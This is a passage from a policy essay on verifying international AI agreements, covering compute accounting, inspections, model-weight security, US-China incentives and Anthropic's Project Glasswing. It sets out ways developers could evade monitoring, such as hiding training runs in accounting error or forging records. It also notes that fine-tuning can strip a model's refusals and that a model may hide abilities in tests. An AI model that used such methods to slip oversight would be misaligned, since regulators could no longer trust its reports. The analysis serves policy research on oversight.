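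A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves at 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so a gap of that size in the log is enough to hide it. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the simple version of their scheme, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%, but 6% of this site's monthly capacity is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so over two months the error could conceal a 10^24 FLOP run.

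A company could also log a secret training run as work for customers. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to catch this, all of which need more research.

Inspectors could check a developer's training records by repeating part of the training. Developers save copies of the model's weights during training, so inspectors could pick two consecutive copies at random, run the recorded code and data on their own computers starting from the earlier copy, and see whether the result roughly matches the later one. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. A developer might still be able to forge records that pass, and researchers are working on tests for forgeries.

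Power meters would provide a rougher check. Chips that draw more power than the declared job needs may be doing something else, and training usually draws power in a different pattern from serving customers. Precise measurement might take millions of sensors, one on every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper, but its measurement error could hide a small job.

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so inspectors could attach devices that copy a random sample of it. Inspectors would learn more from this sample than from a power meter, but the method works only if the data is unencrypted or the owner shares the key. The best versions of the method would also require new hardware around the chips.

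In the most precise method, chips would sign a record of each job using built-in software that the owner can't alter. This method also has the worst security problems. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD use to protect computations and check a chip's software. Baker and colleagues calculate that if governments had to replace insecure chips, 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

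On-site inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The commentary on *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty warns that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept permanent inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

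AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and suggests that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would require the least new technology but the most trust, because auditors could pass on anything they read.

### How could inspectors avoid learning secrets?

In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield concludes from this that inspectors should visit only the largest data centres. AI companies may be even more reluctant than the drug companies were, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

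Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies and protects the computers, so it knows nobody has rigged them. The developer's country controls the building around them, blocks radio signals and searches people for storage devices as they leave. The centre takes in model weights and training records and releases only a short answer, such as whether the developer has complied.

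*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also proposes using a data centre that both sides have verified, along with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. It argues that governments could verify rules on training and using models in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, would be much harder to verify because armies won't want foreigners examining their equipment.

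Some of the tools for checking compliance already exist. Britain's testing institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run a pilot of confidential safety tests, using hardware that lets two parties combine secret data without showing it to each other. But the British institute and the American company were on friendly terms. A Chinese company would have more reason to worry that American engineers had found a way into American-made hardware, and an American company would have the same worry about Chinese-made hardware.

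### What can a model do, and where are its weights?

The jointly guarded centre could also run tests for dangerous capabilities. The testers would bring hacking tasks and the developer would bring its model's weights, and neither would see the other's material. The testers would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later they could take a sample of requests from the developer's public service, run them on the tested copy, and check whether the answers matched. This would catch a developer that submitted a weaker model than the one it sells, but it wouldn't reveal a stronger model that the developer never declared. The capability tests also have a limit, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested.

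No instrument can determine from a file of weights what an AI model will do, whereas arms inspectors could often check compliance by measuring an object. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. American inspectors could distinguish the two by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off.

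Inspectors can check how a developer stores a model's weights and who can access them, but not whether somebody has made another copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure chips might one day keep the weights encrypted so that only other approved chips could run them. This could show that a new model had stayed in approved data centres, provided nobody had copied it before the encryption began.

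The results of security checks are also risky to share, because they show a rival where the defences are weak. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Other countries might accept a certificate from such a programme, but they would have to trust the US government's assessment.

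A company could also leak its own model and blame hackers. The leak would be public, but an intelligence agency might need months to work out who was responsible.

### What research is under way?

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on training, because many experiments are small. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small worldwide.

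Scher lists 28 possible measures against forbidden research and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Both are ready to use. Rewards can encourage whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

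Whistleblowers have a decent chance of exposing a large AI project that violates an agreement, because many people know about the project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small team and watching it closely. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a project.

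National intelligence agencies have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about violations that its own inspectors had missed. They can also work without the consent of the country they are monitoring. But showing their evidence may expose their sources, and other countries may not believe them if they keep it secret.

At companies that accept monitoring, AI tools could read code and flag forbidden methods without showing the rest of the code to a human inspector. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in large training runs. This might catch someone who invented a better algorithm in a hidden laboratory, since they would eventually want to use it on a large computing cluster. Neither kind of check is ready, and companies might find ways to fool them.

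Scher informally estimates that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. He also warns that governments could use the monitoring for political repression. Software that records everything a researcher types could reveal secret experiments, but governments could also use it to identify dissidents.

### Who inspects, and how much certainty is enough?

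When only two countries sign a treaty, they usually inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found this arrangement in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements. Treaties with many members more often use an independent body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The Centre expects a worldwide AI treaty to need a mix of existing systems.

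Any system for checking compliance depends on the continued consent of the countries being checked. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the START nuclear treaties among its case studies. Russia suspended the last of these in 2023, and American inspectors have had no access to its missile bases since.

Even with better technology, countries would still have to decide how many inspections are enough. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

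In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that the companies can report and independent auditors can verify. Rules about the process have an advantage, because an auditor can establish whether a developer ran a required test much more easily than whether the model is safe. The argument is strong for companies that cooperate with auditors, but much weaker for a secret military project, which sends no reports and admits no auditors.

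### Why a fixed limit becomes harder to check

The time a training run takes is its total computation divided by the combined speed of the chips. With 1,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same ability to a sixth each year, as the estimate from benchmark results implies, reaching that ability a year later would take the same chips about five days. The table also shows the time on 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

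| Years later | Computation for the same ability | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5 days | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 19 hours | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 hours | 8 days |

Inspectors who arrive unannounced every 30 days will almost certainly catch a 29-day run in progress, but they have only about a one in six chance of catching a five-day run. A cheat could instead keep the run at 29 days and use fewer chips, about 170 after one year and five after three. A thousand H100s need roughly 1.5 megawatts with cooling, which an electricity company would notice, but sixteen need about 25 kilowatts and could go unnoticed in an office building.

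If the legal limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, inspectors may correctly report full compliance while developers train models the limit was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit each year avoids this but brings more and smaller sites under inspection, eventually including universities and ordinary companies.

### What checks on large training runs would miss

Fine-tuning can make a permitted model more dangerous with very little computation. A fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the run in the example, takes eight chips less than four days. It could make a model better at hacking or stop it from refusing requests. Inspectors at the big data centres would not see a run that took place elsewhere, and a run at a declared site would be smaller than the margin of error in the site's accounts of computation.

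Measuring computation would also reveal almost nothing about small biological models. Sixteen chips could train one the size of AlphaFold 2 in less than six days. To check for dangerous biological tools, countries would have to examine the data and the people who work with it.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can run it without doing any training, and inspectors have no list of the people who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hosting company could look for signs of an attack among its customers, but a criminal could run the model on private hardware instead. Baker and colleagues limited their study to thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

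They also doubt that any system of checks could hold back a given ability forever, because chips keep getting faster and algorithms more efficient. They think verification should focus on the newest models, so that governments understand what these models can do and defenders can use them before the same abilities spread.

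## Would rival states agree, and would delay help?

Whether the United States and China would accept limits on the spread of models depends largely on what each would have to give up. Any limit they did accept would probably delay the spread of a capability rather than stop it for good, so its value depends partly on what defenders do with the extra time.

### What would it take to get an agreement?

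Lewis names three conditions for an agreement between rival states. Governments must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They must also agree that it calls for action, and he thinks China and Russia don't. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon, but it seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development. The talks must also be small, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. He would hold them outside the UN and wouldn't let companies take part as the equals of states.

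A shared crisis helps, but governments have reached agreements without one. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, without a biological attack to prompt either. However, the American military saw little use for these weapons, and no army thinks that about hacking. A few countries can also negotiate an agreement that many others later join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and more than 100 other countries joined later.

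Lewis also recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Both sides would be tempted to do the same with AI. A compute ceiling just above China's largest training run would bind only American companies, while a ban on publishing powerful models would mostly bind Chinese ones, because they publish the best open-weight models.

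### Why rivals might agree about terrorists but not about themselves

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that all states have an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, but that armed forces want those same capabilities. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

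Two simple games with invented payoffs show why these interests lead to different results. In the first, rivals A and B each decide whether to stop their companies from publishing a dangerous model. A country that stops them loses 1 point in sales and influence. If either country allows publication, terrorists get the model and both countries lose 4 points. In the second, each decides whether to give up the capability entirely, including for its own army and spies. A country that keeps it while its rival gives it up gains 2 points, and the rival loses 5. If both keep it, each loses 2 points to the arms race.

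| Who accepts the limit | Limit on publication (A, B) | Limit on having the capability (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | −5, −4 | −5, +2 |
| Only B | −4, −5 | +2, −5 |
| Neither | −4, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B limits publication, A does best to limit it too, because A then loses 1 point instead of 4. Neither country gains by breaking the agreement. But if A expects B to publish anyway, limiting publication only adds to A's losses. Each government therefore needs some assurance that the other will limit publication too, which is easier to get because nobody can publish a model secretly.

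In the second game, A does better by keeping the capability whatever B does. It gets 2 points instead of 0 if B gives the capability up, and loses 2 instead of 5 if B keeps it. B is in the same position, so both keep it and both lose 2 points, although they would be better off if neither had it. To change this, inspectors would have to catch cheating often enough that each state could expect to do worse by cheating than by complying.

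Cooperation in the first game also fails if one country values open models highly. If China lost 5 points instead of 1 by forbidding publication, it would allow publication even if the United States didn't. An agreement therefore depends a good deal on how the Chinese government weighs the influence it gains from open models against the damage that criminals could do with them in China.

### Pressure or conversation?

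McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, agrees that both countries would gain from preventing the release of certain dangerous models. But he thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists. He says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

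He sees three ways to change this. The United States could let China catch up and hope it behaves well, wait for an AI disaster that frightens the Chinese government, or tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He recommends the last. If China were that far behind, it would want limits on American models, even modest ones, and would be more likely to keep its own promises because it feared getting caught.

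McGuire's argument is weakest on what the United States would do with a two-year lead. It would have even less reason to limit itself, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has already said he expects to write the rules and spread them to the world. A rival that is behind may also be reluctant to agree. The Soviet Union accepted its first limits on long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. Tighter chip controls could also increase proliferation. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper write that Chinese policymakers value open-weight models partly because they soften the effect of American chip controls. Still, a chip shortage would delay those models, so tighter controls could be worthwhile even if McGuire is wrong about their effect on negotiations.

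MacCarthy and Schonander would ask for much less. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and explain how they test whether models can help with hacking and weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. Export controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. They think even a joint list of red lines, which the analyst Paul Triolo suggested, is too ambitious for now. Modest expectations seem reasonable, since Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

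Such an exchange could improve tests in both countries. But each government would do only what it already wanted, and the talks would not cover the publication of model weights, which is how criminals are most likely to get a dangerous model. MacCarthy and Schonander leave this out because China would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the US government also encourages open models.

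Loke and Casper would start with open-weight models. Anyone can download and test these, so neither government would have to trust the other or build special equipment. A group of technical experts could begin by sharing concerns and later agree on standards for the riskiest models. The main drawback is that outsiders would find a violation only after the model was published, too late to undo the release, though the check could still deter later ones.

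Chinese officials have given some support both to the view that China would agree to limits and to the view that it wouldn't. The commerce ministry named "non-state actors" among its reasons for the October draft on exports. Loke and Casper report that China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to examine security flaws more thoroughly, and that a think tank linked to the government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. However, Fu Cong, the ambassador who defended open models at the Security Council, was the foreign ministry's head of arms control in 2020. When the United States wanted China to join nuclear talks that year, he said China would be happy to join if the Americans first cut their much larger arsenal to China's level. If China reasons the same way about AI, it won't accept limits that preserve an American lead.

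Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and several colleagues met Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing. The group proposed red lines against AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction or carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. These scientists can't commit the Chinese government to anything, but their support makes it harder to dismiss such limits as an American trick.

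### The objection from countries without frontier models

A rule made by the leading countries could also keep all the others behind. India objected to the nuclear treaty on similar grounds, and after its 1998 tests the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". With AI, buying access to closed models might not make up for losing future open-weight ones. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work and security professionals must apply for fuller access.

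But these countries also suffer from the attacks. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in May 2022 after criminals crippled computer systems at several of its ministries. A poor country with old equipment and few security experts may need a delay more than the United States does, but it benefits only if someone helps it repair its systems in the meantime. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent limit than against a short delay that comes with such help.

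### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states for as long as possible. They would track advanced chips the way governments track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft, and make developers partly liable when misuse of their models does great harm. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level knowledge of viruses. They don't try to keep capabilities from rival superpowers, because they think security strict enough to stop the best intelligence services would cripple AI companies.

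Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI help with biological weapons and with attacks on power or water systems in the second group. A disease can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure. Operators of essential systems may leave flaws unrepaired for years because they can't switch the machines off, because new software won't work with old equipment, or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

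Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, replied to them in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society isn't ready. But she distinguishes controlling the most advanced models from controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can watch the few companies that train them. A fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year.

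She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium over time. Inspectors would at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects long-term controls on AI to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although governments had a physical material to control.

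Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She says governments should use it to help the operators of essential services improve their security, build the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. To protect against disease, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI gets less practical as the number of developers grows and also blocks good uses.

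The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Toner supports limited measures that delay the spread of a capability, and she likes the current practice of releasing open equivalents only months or years after the closed models. She also admits that preparation may fail, either because AI advances too quickly or because a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Her argument doesn't cover AI that escapes human control. The two sides still disagree about whether governments should prepare for terrorists getting a capability or try to prevent it from ever happening. The falling cost of training supports Toner's position on this point, since nobody has proposed a way to hold back a given capability indefinitely without monitoring more and more people.

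### How much is a delay worth?

A delay helps more if defenders make quick use of it. Suppose they halve their exposure to an attack every h months. After t months, the share that remains is

E(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The halving times in this table are assumptions chosen to show the effect, and nobody has measured them.

| Assumed halving time | Exposure left after 7 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
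|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 82% | 71% | 50% |

If defenders halve their exposure every three months, about 6% of it remains after a 12-month delay. If halving it takes them 24 months, about 71% remains after the same delay.

Delay is still useful where defence is slow, because it prevents the attacks that would have happened during it, when exposure was highest. If damage is proportional to exposure, a 12-month delay prevents as much damage as about four months of attacks at the starting level when exposure halves every three months, and about ten months' worth when it halves every 24. When defences improve slowly, a delay prevents more damage in total, but more exposure remains when it ends. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to worry most about these cases, but as Toner argues, a delay alone doesn't solve them.

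The average can also hide the most vulnerable targets, and attackers can focus on the systems that are repaired most slowly. Suppose 80% of the exposure is in software, where it halves every three months, and 20% is in old equipment, where it halves every 24 months. After a year, 19% of the original exposure remains, about three-quarters of it in the old equipment.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best real test of preparation so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the project began with about 50 partners and was growing to roughly 200 by the summer. MacCarthy and Schonander put the number at 150 organisations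 in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. By October the total was at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. These figures count flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed.

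Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which companies everywhere build into their products. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic sent about 175 of these reports unchecked at the maintainers' request, but people, mostly at outside security firms, had to check the rest first. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in about three weeks. They were faster largely because they could change the code themselves instead of waiting for a volunteer.

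Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, but the public record shows few. In early November, the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 possible flaws listed in Anthropic's open-source ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

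The real number of fixes is certainly higher than 217, because Anthropic rarely updates the ledger, which also leaves out the partners' own software. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September. But even these numbers are low compared with the 23,019 findings already in the ledger in May. If maintainers had halved the number of unfixed findings every 24 months, they would have fixed about 3,300 by early November. On this evidence, open-source software belongs with the slow defences, although its maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

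Some findings also mattered less than Anthropic's figures suggest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws. Most may have been of little use to attackers, or the early warnings may have worked. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, as Anthropic does.

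In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims because the company withholds the details. Anthropic replies that publishing a flaw before people have installed the fix would put them at risk. Both points are fair, and an independent body with access to the full data could settle much of the disagreement without helping attackers.

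In October, Anthropic tried to speed up bug reporting with a scanning service that sends unchecked reports to maintainers who sign up for it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Skipping the checks removes one delay but gives the maintainers more work. The maintainers of curl had received only a handful of reports from Mythos in the spring. Of 34 published reports, they rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to check.

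The head start lasted about seven months, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Large companies with their own engineers used it well. Open-source projects would have benefited more from extra people to check and repair the code than from extra time, and governments could pay for those people without waiting for China or anyone else to sign an agreement.

### Biological defence and disinformation

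Governments could improve some biological defences within months by requiring companies to screen DNA orders or by stockpiling masks. New vaccines, broad antiviral drugs and the factories to make them take years, so a halving time of 24 months may even be optimistic for these. A delay would therefore prevent a lot of harm but leave much of the danger in place. This is the strongest argument for the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on publishing expert-level virology models, especially if governments use the extra years to build those defences. Toner thought in 2025 that the time to prepare had already begun, because developers' tests suggested that models would soon help novices make known pathogens.

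Most of the time to prepare for disinformation has passed, because persuasive open-weight models are already available. Defences don't build up steadily either, because an operator who loses a hundred fake accounts can open a hundred more. The idea of halving exposure hardly applies to disinformation. Delaying the next model would probably achieve less than finding fake accounts faster and limiting how many people they reach.
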